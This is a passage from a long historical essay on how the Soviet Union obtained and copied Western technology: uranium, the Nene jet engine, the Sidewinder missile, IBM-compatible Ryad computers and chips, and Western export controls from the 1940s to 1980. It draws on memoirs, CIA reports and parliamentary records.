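The shortage of ore probably delayed the Soviet programme by a year or two. Kurchatov later estimated that the 100 tonnes of uranium captured in Germany had brought the production reactor forward by about a year. If so, uranium must have been the bottleneck, and plentiful ore in 1945 would have saved even more time. The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, and the Americans took 31. The Soviets should have been quicker, because they knew which methods worked and already had the design. Scarce uranium is one likely reason they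 were not, though the war had also wrecked much of their industry.

The Trust caused only part of this delay. Even without it, the Soviets would have been short of uranium in 1945, because they had neglected to look for it and could hardly have shipped ore from the Congo during the war. After the war, the Trust stopped them from making up the shortage by buying abroad.

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying saved them two or three years. This saving and the delay caused by the ore shortage can't be compared as separate effects. A bomb design is no use without plutonium, which is made from uranium, so the scarcer the uranium was, the less time a stolen design could save.

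### Why Britain sold its best jet engines

In 1946 Britain was ahead of the Soviet Union in jet engines and deep in debt. That spring Moscow ordered 20 Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent engines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow threatened that a refusal would harm relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber.

The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned Prime Minister Clement Attlee that the Soviets might be producing copies within three to five years. "How mad we are!" he burst out at one meeting. The Air Ministry was calmer, betting that better engines would soon replace the ones being sold. Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any customer.

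Moscow also wanted to buy Meteor and Vampire jet fighters. In September 1946 Attlee compromised by approving the engines and refusing the aircraft. *Klimov*, a company-approved biography of the Soviet engine designer Vladimir Klimov, quotes Attlee's reasoning that a refusal would only cause trouble and suspicion (Sukhanovsky, 2012). Two years later, a junior minister told Parliament that the Nene had come off the secret list in the normal way and that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy (Hansard, 1948).

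Stalin reportedly asked what kind of fool would sell his own secrets. His officials replied that the engines were no longer secret, because the British were selling licences to other countries. Rolls-Royce supplied 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents, according to the Minister of Supply (Hansard, 1951).

### Copying the Nene

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The Nene had a centrifugal compressor, in which a single spinning wheel flung the air outwards. It was simpler to build than an axial compressor, which pushes air straight back through many rows of small blades.

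The Soviets were already building copies of two captured German jet engines, but these gave less than half the Nene's thrust and wore out much sooner. Klimov had spent the 1930s turning a licensed French piston engine into a Soviet one. In mid-1946 his bureau began designing a jet engine, the VK-1, from a few journal articles and one photograph of a Nene in cross-section.

In December 1946 Klimov went to England with the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan and, according to the online history *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, the metallurgist S. T. Kishkin. Rolls-Royce showed them clean workshops and some drawings. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that the Soviet Union also received technical documentation, while Sukhanovsky writes that it copied the Nene without any. The two sources may mean different documents, since a buyer would normally get operating manuals, which are much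 less useful for copying an engine than production drawings.

Engineers from several Soviet plants gathered at Factory No. 45 in Moscow, where they took the Nene engines apart, measured them and drew every part. They used up six engines on drawings, materials analysis and endurance tests, and finished the study in about two months in early 1947. When Klimov's designers asked to improve a few details, he told them to copy the engine exactly and make changes only after they had gained experience.

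Klimov's engineers converted the dimensions from inches easily, but they had to work out the tolerances themselves. They relied on their experience with piston engines, which were mechanically more complicated than the Nene.

The turbine blade metal was the hardest thing to copy. The blades spin at high speed in gas at roughly a thousand degrees, and ordinary steel would stretch and break. Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot and the designer's nephew, trained as a student at a factory making the Soviet copy. Workers there told him that in England the secret workshops were the ones that made the alloy and machined the blades, while in the Soviet factory it was the assembly shop that was secret.

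The Soviets owned 25 Nene engines and could cut up as many blades as they liked for analysis. They did not need the metal shavings that, in a popular story, Klimov picked up from the Rolls-Royce factory floor by dropping his handkerchief. Sukhanovsky dismisses the story as factory folklore. Chemical analysis would give the proportions of the nickel-chromium alloy, but Soviet metallurgists had to find out by experiment how to melt, forge and heat-treat it so that blades lasted. The shape of the blades was easier to copy and also valuable. Klimov's veterans recalled that the British had run ten thousand airflow tests to get their compressor and turbine designs right.

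The Soviets called their copy of the Nene the RD-45. Mikoyan's MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947 with a British-built Nene, and Soviet copies went into the first production aircraft about 18 months after the first British engines arrived. The MiG-15 was in squadrons by October 1949, when a near-exact copy of the Nene was in quantity production, a British official told Parliament in a debate reported by Flight International. That was three years after the first deliveries, at the short end of Bevin's range.

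Klimov then finished the VK-1, which he had revised after studying the real engines. It took in more air than the Nene and produced 2,700 kg of thrust, compared with 2,270. His engineers recalled that he refused to let them run it any hotter, which avoided putting more strain on the blades, but Stepan Mikoyan attributed the extra thrust to better blade material and higher temperatures. The VK-1 passed its state tests in early 1949. The MiG-15 with the new engine took longer. It suffered from vibration and unstable airflow, and passed only on the fourth attempt.

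### What the sale cost Britain

MiG-15s appeared over Korea in November 1950 and outclassed every American aircraft there until the F-86 Sabre arrived. A minister confirmed to Parliament that British analysts had examined captured parts and found copies of the Nene, some developed for greater thrust (Hansard, 1951). General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version was better than any American jet engine of the day.

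Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Supply, said that the sale had cut Britain's lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). His ministry put the 1946 lead at about five years. Sandys had little reason to play down the damage, since his party had not made the sale. One angry member of Parliament claimed that it had saved the Soviets ten to twelve years of research.

Two years is more plausible than ten, because the Soviets had other routes to a good engine. A defender of the sale argued in Parliament that without the Nene they might have gone on developing German designs (Hansard, 1953), and Soviet designers were already working on axial engines. Large four-engined jet bombers flew over Red Square on May Day 1954. Their axial engines looked more powerful than those of Britain's Comet 2 airliner. Washington had spent years trying to stop Britain from exporting the Comet, for fear that the Soviets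 would copy its engines.

Rolls-Royce stayed ahead in engine development, as it had promised. The Air Ministry had assumed that this would keep British squadrons ahead too, but they got little benefit from it. The Royal Navy's first Nene-powered fighter did not enter service until 1951, almost two years after the MiG-15. The RAF had to wait until 1954 for the Hawker Hunter, which used the more advanced Avon engine.

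Attlee's compromise also withheld the wrong product. Mikoyan's bureau could design an excellent airframe without seeing a Vampire, but it lacked an engine as powerful as the Nene.

### The missile from the Taiwan Strait

The AIM-9B Sidewinder, which entered American service in 1956, steered itself towards the heat of a jet's exhaust. On 24 September 1958, Taiwanese pilots fired it near Wenzhou, on the Chinese coast, in the first air combat with guided missiles.

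The usual story, which may be true but has only thin evidence behind it, is that one Sidewinder hit a Chinese fighter without exploding and stuck in the airframe, and the pilot flew home with it. MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets* dates the hit to 28 September, four days after the battle. The historians Shen and Xia (2012), who worked in Chinese and Russian archives, mention only a missile that landed unexploded. Their source for this episode is the memoirs of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

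*R-3S*, a detailed reference page about the Soviet copy on the website Armed Conflicts, repeats the story of the lodged missile but adds that several others missed and landed in Chinese territory. It also says that about 2,000 pieces reached Moscow in various states of damage, which sounds more like the remains of several missiles than one intact dud. It is much better established that the Soviets got American hardware through China, because the copy was so similar to the original that it fitted American launchers.

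According to Khrushchev, the Chinese first ignored the Soviet request for the missile, then said they were studying it themselves, and after several months handed it over badly reassembled and without the heat sensor. He never learned whether they had lost the sensor or kept it. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of material on the R-12 ballistic missile. Shen and Xia count the quarrel among the reasons he broke his promise to give China a sample atomic bomb.

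### Building the K-13

On 28 November 1958 the Soviet government ordered a Moscow factory to copy the Sidewinder as the K-13. The first job was to sort the pieces, which the Chinese had packed in plastic. By one account, bone carvers from Yakutia did the sorting.

The Sidewinder's layout surprised Soviet designers. The online history *R-3, R-13M guided missile* (2020) explains that they had treated a missile as a small pilotless aircraft steered from outside, which made their missiles heavy, complicated and expensive. The Sidewinder was small and simple and guided itself. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, a Soviet engineer, later called it "a university offering a course in missile construction technology" (quoted in EurAsian Times' *AIM-9X Sidewinder*).

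Soviet industry could not make the Sidewinder's solid fuel, so the engineers substituted an inferior one of their own. The heat-seeking head caused even more trouble. Two institutes designed competing versions, and the one from NII-569 won. The Soviets also had help from a spy, Stig Wennerström, the Swedish air attaché in Washington, who took part in Sweden's negotiations to build the Sidewinder under licence. His help makes it hard to say how much they learned from the pieces alone.

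The work went quickly at first. The K-13 made its first guided flight in October 1959, and the government ordered production on 2 February 1960, 16 months after the battle. An improved version, the R-3S, formally entered service in March 1962. The Soviets were four to six years behind the Sidewinder's entry into service, and for the first two of those years they had no sample.

The R-3S was unreliable. North Vietnamese pilots fired 46 of them in 1966 and claimed 16 aircraft, while Indian pilots fired at least 14 in two wars and shot down only one. The original design was partly to blame, since both the original and the copy needed a target that stayed in front of them and did not turn hard.

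Czechoslovakia built the R-3S under licence, with Soviet production documents and after a visit from six Soviet specialists. This was far more help than the Soviets had when they received a crate of broken parts, yet every Czechoslovak missile missed in the first tests. Later tests went well after the manufacturer corrected the faults.

### How much the samples conveyed

| | Atomic bomb | Nene engine | Sidewinder |
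|---|---|---|---|
| What reached the Soviets | Stolen design, Smyth Report | 25 working engines, a factory tour | Damaged pieces, a spy's reports |
| What they already had | Strong physicists, little uranium | Piston-engine industry, German jets | Heavier missiles of their own |
| Hardest thing to supply | Uranium | Turbine-blade alloy | Solid fuel, heat seeker |
| Time to a result | 4 years from stolen design to test | 3 years from delivery to squadrons | 16 months from battle to production order |

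These times are not strictly comparable, since a single test explosion is a different achievement from a squadron of fighters. But they differ more because of what the Soviets already had than because of how complete the sample was. The Soviets took longer to get from complete engines to a fighting weapon than from broken missiles to a production order, because the engine needed a metal that Soviet industry had to learn to make. The engineers could use a worse fuel in the missile, but there was no such substitute for uranium.

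The bomb was the only one of the three for which the West tried to withhold a raw material, and this delayed the Soviet programme by perhaps a year or two. Withholding a raw material works well when the rival has none, but the Soviet Union had plenty of uranium under territory it ruled or occupied. Once it had found and mined the ore, the Trust could no longer constrain the programme.

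## Cloning Western computers and chips, 1964–1991

In the 1960s the Soviet Union had very little software, which was the main reason it chose to copy an American computer. Together with its East European allies, it developed a family of machines that could run the software of IBM, the dominant American manufacturer. The official name was the Unified System, or ES after its Russian initials, but most people called it Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". Soviet factories also copied American integrated circuits, or chips, which combine many transistors on one piece of silicon.

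Two leaders of the programme later defended it in memoirs. V. K. Levin, who headed the preliminary project in 1967, wrote the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the chief designer from 1977 to 1990, wrote the museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Neither was likely to conclude that the whole programme was a mistake, but both are frank about the machines' faults.

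### Why the bloc followed IBM

According to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979), the Soviet Union built the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe in 1951. By the mid-1960s, the United States had an overwhelming lead. Soviet designers had concentrated on machines for scientific calculation, while American companies had found a far larger market in payrolls, stock records and other office work.

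About 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, with no common standard. The BESM-6, the best Soviet machine, handled text in units of six bits, and the popular Minsk-32 used seven. Computer centres also had to maintain their own machines and often modified them, so even two computers of the same model could not always run the same programs.

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that all ran the same programs, so a customer who outgrew one model could move to a bigger one without rewriting its software. IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet Union had its own family, the Ural-11, -14 and -16, but built only 325 of them. They were hard to program and poorly suited to office work.

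On 27 January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended that the new Soviet computer family follow the System/360, so that it could use IBM's software. Dorodnitsyn later told officials that the Soviet stock of software was roughly at the American level of 1960. Soviet researchers also found that programs for the IBM machines needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on the BESM-6. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that avoiding risk mattered even more than gaining the software. IBM's design had already succeeded, and several other Western companies had built successful computers based on it.

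The date of the decision is disputed. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet academician had leaked it about ten years earlier, which would mean 1964. The official history gives December 1969. The memoirs describe a recommendation in 1967 and nearly three years of argument before the government decided.

### The objections

The ministry first gave the project to the Moscow institute of Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6. The institute showed little enthusiasm and responded with a report of about fifty pages. Lebedev told Levin in 1967 that he saw no advantage in making large and small machines compatible, because they would solve such different problems that nobody would need to move a program between them. His view was reasonable for scientific computing, where he had made his name, but it overlooked factories and ministries whose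 records would outgrow their first computers.

Some designers doubted that they could achieve exact compatibility, especially under an embargo that made IBM's documents hard to get. They preferred to take IBM's ideas and improve on them. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), others found copying degrading.

The best-known opponent was Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural family and was now a deputy chief designer of Ryad. In the late summer of 1969 he proposed switching to the computers that ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany made under licence from the American company RCA. RCA's designs also followed the System/360 architecture, but ICL and Siemens were willing to help, and the Soviet Union already had some of their machines.

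Levin plays down this quarrel because the rival systems were so similar, but European engineers could have explained how they built their computers, while the American embargo kept IBM from doing the same. The government considered buying European licences until the end of 1969 but never released the foreign currency. In December it confirmed the choice of IBM, and Rameev left the project.

The East Europeans also objected. Four of the five countries that joined in 1968 already had licences for Western-style computers that were incompatible with Ryad. The exception was East Germany, which had been copying IBM on its own and would later run an expensive chip programme. As a compromise, the Ryad family included a Hungarian model based on a French design and a Czechoslovak one that was only partly compatible.

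### Copying the architecture

A computer's architecture is the set of rules its programs rely on. It specifies which instructions the machine executes, how it represents numbers and text, and how it exchanges data with disks and printers. The implementation is the hardware that carries out those rules. IBM kept the two separate so it could sell cheap and expensive computers that ran the same software. Its small 360-30 took 40 microseconds to add two numbers and its large 360-75 took 0.8, but both gave the same answer.

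Because of this separation, any machine that obeys the same instructions can run the same programs, even if all its circuits are different. IBM had to publish the instructions because its customers needed them to write programs. Patents did not cover the instructions, and Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals.

Goodman concluded that the United States had no effective way to deny the bloc the software or its documentation. Thousands of IBM customers around the world had copies. Several bloc countries had legally bought small and medium-sized System/360s, which entitled them to join the IBM users' group and exchange programs with its members. A serious attempt to cut off this access would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

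The CIA judged in 1980 that IBM's documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the Ryad designers more than its hardware had. The aircraft itself had mattered more with the B-29, which the Soviets could not start copying until they had complete examples.

Goodman calls the result "functional duplication" and distinguishes it from strict reverse engineering, which would have reproduced the machine down to its components. Nobody had done that with a major computer system. The bloc later took the same approach to minicomputers, modelling its SM-4 on Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-11.

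### What the bloc had to build itself

The Ryad designers could not use IBM's circuits, which were hybrids of separate components. They used integrated circuits instead, because Soviet factories were learning to make them. In most System/360 models, the layer just below the architecture was a stored microprogram that broke each instruction into small steps and timed them to suit IBM's circuits. It was practically useless on circuits that ran at different speeds. The CIA found signs that the Soviets had tried using IBM's microprogram anyway in their first model, the ES-1020, and thought this might explain why the early machines failed. Within two months of its debut, the ES-1020 was back at the Minsk factory for redesign. The Soviets then wrote their own microprograms.

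IBM's operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's memory and other resources, were easier to transfer. An East German ES-1040 ran one without modification, but Hungarian specialists failed to run a System/360 program on the ES-1020. Each small difference in the hardware required another correction, and young programmers found the work tedious. The system messages stayed in English, so some Soviet operators kept a dictionary beside them.

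Western experts judged that adapting the operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. Imitators in Mansfield's study took about 70% as long as the innovator on average, so the bloc did badly on this measure. It did gain access to the far larger stock of programs that IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars writing for those systems. But most Ryad installations had too little memory for many of these programs, and the bloc had too few trained people to adapt the rest.

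The largest early model, the ES-1050, shows how published research can mislead engineers trying to catch up. Western engineers had written a great deal about the advantages of multilayer circuit boards, and the Soviets used twelve-layer boards in the ES-1050. American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar circuits, because each extra layer increased the number of defective boards. The CIA thought the Soviets might not have noticed that Western enthusiasm for adding layers had faded. Some ES-1050s worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation.

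### Output and reliability

The Soviets had planned to begin series production of Ryad computers in 1970. They began on a small scale in 1972, and in August 1973 the CIA reported that the programme was at least three years behind schedule. One senior planner had spoken of making 12,000 to 15,000 computers with integrated circuits between 1971 and 1975. According to Przhijalkovskiy's figures, Soviet and Bulgarian factories had built 1,025 Ryads by the end of 1975.

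Components were the main bottleneck. The CIA calculated that building 3,000 of the simplest Ryads a year would take 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. The Soviet Union made perhaps 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the armed forces wanted many of those. Each installation also needed magnetic disk units, which Soviet industry hardly made.

Customers also had little reason to buy Ryads quickly. An ES-1020 cost an estimated 600,000 roubles, nearly twice as much as the old Minsk-32, which did about the same amount of work. The Minsk factory, which was supposed to switch to making Ryads, planned to triple its output of the Minsk-32 instead.

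Output then rose to a little over 1,000 Ryads a year and stayed there until 1990. The total reached 16,919, not counting machines imported from East Germany. Soviet factories had made only 454 BESM-6s and 3,906 transistor-based Minsk computers. Ryad was therefore a great success by Soviet standards, though the factories took two decades to build half as many Ryads as IBM had built System/360s by 1970.

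Many of these computers sat idle much of the time. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its ES-1020 in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated, and used it for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. Przhijalkovskiy blames much of the unreliability on the chips, because the chemical industry could not supply consistent plastic for sealing their cases. The designers improved later models. The ES-1061, which replaced the ES-1060, was twice as fast and three times as reliable.

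### The lag behind the West

The table compares some Western products with their equivalents in the bloc. A gate array is a chip with a standard grid of logic circuits that a computer maker can connect to suit its own design.

| Technology | First Western use | Bloc equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1965 | ES-1020, 1972 | 7 years |
| IBM System/370 | 1970–71 | Second-generation Ryads, 1977–79 | 7 or 8 years |
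| Large computers built with gate arrays | 1976 | ES-1087, 1988 (never mass-produced) | 12 years |
| IBM personal computer | 1981 | ES-1840, 1986 | 5 years |

The lag for the System/370 understates how far behind the bloc was. The second-generation Ryads that the Soviets shipped in late 1979 did not yet support the System/370's best-known feature, virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory.

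In 1980 the CIA estimated that the lag had been about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected it to grow. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. That forecast can't be compared directly with the seven-year estimate because it was about machines in use, which are older than the newest ones on sale. However, the delay with gate arrays suggests that the CIA was right that the lag would grow.

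Personal computers had the shortest lag but were still scarce. In January 1986 the Soviet government ordered three ministries to start producing about a million of them as soon as possible. The Minsk factory, which made the ES models, had built only 115,780 when it stopped production in 1997. It could make its more powerful models only after 1990, when, according to Przhijalkovskiy, it became possible to buy the microprocessors abroad.

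### Copying a chip

An integrated circuit is built up in patterned layers. The manufacturer adds impurities to selected areas of a silicon wafer to form transistors, then lays insulation and metal wiring on top, with a separate mask to define the pattern at each step. A copier works through these layers in reverse:

1. Dissolve the package with acid and photograph the metal wiring through a microscope.
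2. Etch that layer away, photograph the one below, and continue down to the silicon.
3. Stain the silicon so that the areas with different impurities show up.
4. Line up the photographs, trace every transistor and connection, and draw the circuit.
5. Make a new set of masks and try to produce the chip.

A simple chip of the 1960s had so few transistors that a small team could trace its circuit by hand from photographs. The photographs did not show how long or at what temperature impurities had diffused into the silicon, or how clean the factory had to be.

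The Soviet 155 series, used in the early Ryads, was a copy of Texas Instruments' 7400 series, with the same pin layout and the same rated performance. The first circuit diagrams the Soviets issued with the ES-1020 and ES-1030 were identical to the American ones. But the factories ran into production problems, and later Soviet chips had an extra transistor.

The probable reason is that one of the output transistors in this type of circuit tends to saturate, which makes it slow to switch off. American manufacturers had learned to prevent this by adding traces of gold to a precise part of the chip. The gold would not show in a photograph of the layout, and a Soviet factory that knew about it would still have had to learn how to place it. The extra transistor solved the same problem with circuitry. The CIA also considered it possible that the Soviets had borrowed the arrangement from an older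 American design. Either way, it judged that Soviet skill in making these chips was five to seven years behind.

The copy also seems to have been worse than its specifications. Przhijalkovskiy rates the 155 series half as good as the American original, and the series lacked the more complex chips in the Texas Instruments range. The ES-1020 used only eight types of Soviet chip. Soviet factories were making twenty more types by the time it went into production, but its design was already fixed.

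The embargo was much more effective against chips than against software. By 1973 CoCom's controls had kept the Soviet Union from buying a complete chip factory, according to the CIA, although many individual machines had arrived, legally and illegally. Circuit boards were easier to obtain, because a French company helped build a $55 million plant in Minsk that made a million eight-layer boards a year. The bloc could learn IBM's architecture from books, but it had to learn to make good chips largely by itself.

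### Did copying cause the backwardness?

The CIA predicted in 1973 that Ryad would keep the Soviet industry behind the West. Soviet factories were reluctant to change a product once they were making it, so they would probably freeze the design, and IBM had already moved on to the System/370.

The historian Chris Miller argues more broadly in *Chip War* (2022) that copying had worked for nuclear weapons, which the superpowers built only in the tens of thousands, but was poorly suited to chips. American companies were learning to make chips in far greater numbers and improved them every year, so a Soviet copy was obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Copying also let American companies set the direction of Soviet technology.

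Miller is right that a follower who copies each new model of a fast-moving leader will never catch up. But copying caused Soviet backwardness only if its industry would have done better with its own designs, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

The Soviet lag predated Ryad. The first large American transistor computer went on sale in 1958, and the Soviet M-220, a transistor version of an important scientific machine, appeared in late 1964. That six-year gap is close to the seven years between the System/360 and the ES-1020.

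Other companies copied IBM's architecture successfully. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu in Japan were using gate arrays by 1976, before IBM was. They had advantages that the Soviets lacked, including open access to Western suppliers, and Amdahl's founder had helped to design the System/360. Still, their success shows that a manufacturer could follow IBM's architecture without ending up with inferior chips.

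The best evidence comes from Poland. In 1974 Polish engineers finished the ES-1032, which had the same architecture as the other Ryads but used genuine Texas Instruments chips. The Soviet ES-1033, finished two years later, was only slightly faster.

| | Polish ES-1032 | Soviet ES-1033 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 1 | 3 |
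| Power supply | 23 kVA | 40 kVA |
| Floor space | 80 m² | 120 m² |

Przhijalkovskiy attributes the difference to the quality of the components. The Poles also gained from using larger circuit boards and replacing the old magnetic memory with semiconductors. None of these hardware improvements required a different architecture. Soviet designers could not simply do the same, because the military banned foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent.

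A supporter of Miller could fairly object that Soviet chips were also copies, so the Polish computer shows only that copying chips did more harm than copying an architecture. There is no comparable test for chips. But the extra transistor in the 155 series suggests that Soviet engineers could alter a circuit when they had to. They had much more trouble with materials and manufacturing, and a chip of their own design would have needed the same furnaces and unreliable plastic. The BESM-6, a native design, also suffered from slow memory and poor disks and printers.

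Central planning would have hampered native computers as well. Goodman explains that a computer factory's most important target might be the number of processors it made. Repairing old machines did not count towards that target, and introducing a new model put it at risk. The history of the gate arrays fits this description. Chip factories resisted making them because a computer needed hundreds of different types in small quantities, which was unprofitable. In 1983 the main Ryad institute in Moscow set up a department to design its own, but two years later the minister took the department away, which led to years of quarrels. The ES-1087 finally passed its tests in 1988, but the factory chosen to build it refused.

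Compatibility with IBM closed off some options. In the late 1970s the chip industry proposed building large computers from a few standard microprocessors that it could have mass-produced profitably. The Ryad designers rejected the idea because the new machines could not have run IBM's programs or those already written for Ryad. Given the state of Soviet chips, the proposal might well have failed, but a country with its own architecture would have been freer to try it. Levin also praises the PS-2000, a successful Soviet computer for parallel calculation that was incompatible with Ryad.

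On balance, weak components and central planning explain more of the growing lag than copying does. Copying made it very unlikely that the bloc would ever overtake IBM, but the native computers of the 1960s had shown little sign of doing so either.

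## From controlling products to controlling know-how, 1969–1980

While the Ryad designers were adapting IBM's computers, other Soviet industries began to buy Western machinery openly. The United States had maintained a near-embargo on the Soviet bloc for almost twenty years. From 1969, as tensions eased during détente, Congress repeatedly rewrote the export law, mostly to encourage trade.

The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, later reviewed the files on eight disputed sales. Its *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) recounts that President Nixon refused three times to let an American company sell 311 gear-cutting machines to Soviet vehicle plants, then approved the sale in May 1971. In the meantime, officials discussed trading the licences for better treatment of American prisoners in North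 Vietnam. In March 1972 Nixon dropped American objections to other countries equipping Poland to mass-produce integrated circuits, although the Defense and Commerce departments opposed the decision.

The Defense Science Board task force observed in 1976 that communist countries had become mainly interested in know-how, which would let them make things themselves and permanently improve their industries. It also observed that American firms were no longer the only ones selling it.

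### The Bryant grinders

In August 1972 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 168 precision grinding machines to the Soviet Union by the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND Corporation study, describes the sale from both the American and the Soviet side. The machines ground the grooves of miniature ball bearings, which have many civilian uses but also go into the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Poor bearings make a gyroscope drift, which causes the missile to miss its target.

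GAO's account of a bearing-machine sale matches the details of this one, though it does not name the company. Commerce had revoked similar licences in 1961. Four months before the 1972 approval, a committee of the departments concerned unanimously advised against the sale, and its advice reached the White House just before Nixon's visit to Moscow. After he returned, officials reopened the case. A Commerce technician went to Switzerland, watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side, and concluded that they were comparable. The Defense Department then withdrew its objection without considering whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling theirs. Nixon's stated policy had been that the availability of comparable foreign machines could not justify exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons.

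Less than a year later, the Soviet Union began flight-testing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Critics, including a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, charged that the Soviets could not have put these missiles into production without the American machines.

By 1981 the intelligence agencies officially held that the grinders had arrived too late to matter much for that generation of missiles. The Soviets already owned similar machines from other countries, and some American firms had switched to Japanese ones. Others disagreed, still insisting that the Bryant machines were making a distinctive contribution. The CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981) attributed Soviet missile accuracy partly to American guidance components that the Soviets had acquired and copied.

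The charge is more plausible if it is about quantity. An American intelligence official testified in 1976 that the Soviets had flown reasonably good gyroscopes before the sale, but that making enough of them for even one type of missile would take a large national industry. American manufacturers rejected about nine in ten sets of bearings, so a country with worse grinders could still get excellent bearings by making and rejecting more. Better machines would have let the Soviets build guidance systems faster and more cheaply. GAO found that the reviewing officials had expected the sale to relieve a military shortage of bearings.

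The Soviets also learned to make the grinders. In the late 1960s Bryant's president toured the Il'ich factory in Leningrad and told his hosts that even if he gave them all his drawings they would gain nothing, because they lacked the equipment, materials and people. By about 1974 the factory had six machines on trial: two Bryants, two exact copies and two of Soviet design. All six passed. The factory built 53 of the Soviet machines in 1977, and output reached 234 in 1979. This account comes from celebratory reports in Soviet newspapers. If it is roughly true, the Soviets went from buying the grinders to mass-producing their own in about five years, with help from research institutes and much political attention. They made the first decisions in 1971, when trade was expanding, so fear of an embargo was probably not their main reason for building their own.

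### The Bucy Report

The Defense Science Board's 1976 study is usually called the Bucy Report, after J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force. The report, as quoted in Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, defines technology as the specific know-how required to define a product that meets a need, design it and manufacture it. This definition excludes both science and the products themselves.

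The task force ranked seventeen ways this know-how could reach a buyer. Panels on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors each rated them, and their ratings agreed closely.

| Channels, from most to least revealing | Usual rating |
|---|---|
| Turnkey factories (handed over ready to run); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; continuing technical exchanges; training | High |
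| Production equipment with know-how; engineering documents; consulting; licences with know-how | Medium to high |
| Documented proposals; production equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Mostly low |
| Licences without know-how; products without operating and maintenance data; undocumented proposals; sales literature; trade exhibits | Low |

In the top-ranked channels, the seller keeps teaching the buyer, often for several years. The buyer asks a question, tries out the answer, runs into a new problem and comes back. Someone who has only the product gets no such help. The task force therefore wanted the government to judge a product by what its owner could do with it and to worry less about what the owner might learn from it.

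A grinder sold without instruction would rank eleventh among the seventeen channels for know-how. But the task force also wanted tight control of "keystone" production equipment, because a factory can use a machine to make strategic goods without understanding how to build another.

It gave little weight to a buyer's promises about how a purchase would be used. A computer sale to the Soviet Union's Kama River truck plant in 1975 shows why. American officials wanted the seller's staff to report how the plant was using the machine, but the company feared that the Soviets would accuse its staff of espionage. The two sides settled on monthly reports from the plant's own representative, countersigned by the company.

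The controls were meant to preserve the American lead over the Soviet Union. The task force would have let the Soviets buy technology that gave them only a small, "evolutionary" improvement, since they would soon have reached it anyway. It would have denied them anything that amounted to a "revolutionary" jump from their current practice.

The task force based its ranking on experience and admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary". Its low opinion of reverse engineering may also reflect commercial habits, since a company that can buy a licence has little reason to take a competitor's product apart. The CIA pointed out in 1981 that methods of copying that are too expensive for ordinary business become useful to a military rival with no legal way to get the technology. The task force made an exception for computers because it thought that merely having them trained Soviet programmers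 and managers.

### The Military Critical Technologies List

Bucy's group had hoped to trade tighter control of know-how for looser control of products. It wanted to shorten CoCom's list drastically and answer 90% of licence requests within ten days. Congress wrote the idea of "critical technologies" into the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Defense Department published its first list of them in October 1980.

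According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Military Critical Technologies List covered fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors, advanced optics and underwater systems. Gustafson found that the 1980 version had dozens of very general entries, such as videodisk recording and polymeric materials, and did not clearly explain how any of them would reach the Soviets. He wrote that if the list had automatically become the basis for licensing, the whole Commerce Department would have been too small to administer it. The list was only advisory at first, and officials continued to review product exports case by case.

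Controlling know-how led to broad lists because the same skill often serves both civilian and military products. The chemical company DuPont first developed the fibre Kevlar for car tyres. Defence contractors came across it at an aerospace fair, and it was later used in the casing of the Trident I missile. An official can allow tyres and forbid missile casings, but both depend on the same know-how for making the fibre.

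Controls on know-how were also harder to enforce than controls on products. In mid-1978 the Commerce Department licensed an American company to give the Soviets technical data on protective metal coatings, some of them suitable for jet engines. The government suspended the licences in January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan. By then the company had handed over all the data and part of the training. Most of the related production equipment had not left, so the suspension could still stop it.

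Much know-how also moved in conversations that customs officers would not see. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) quotes a 1973 telegram in which the State Department said it did not want to interfere in American firms' discussions with East European clients, even about making embargoed goods. It often simply reminded the firm of the rules.

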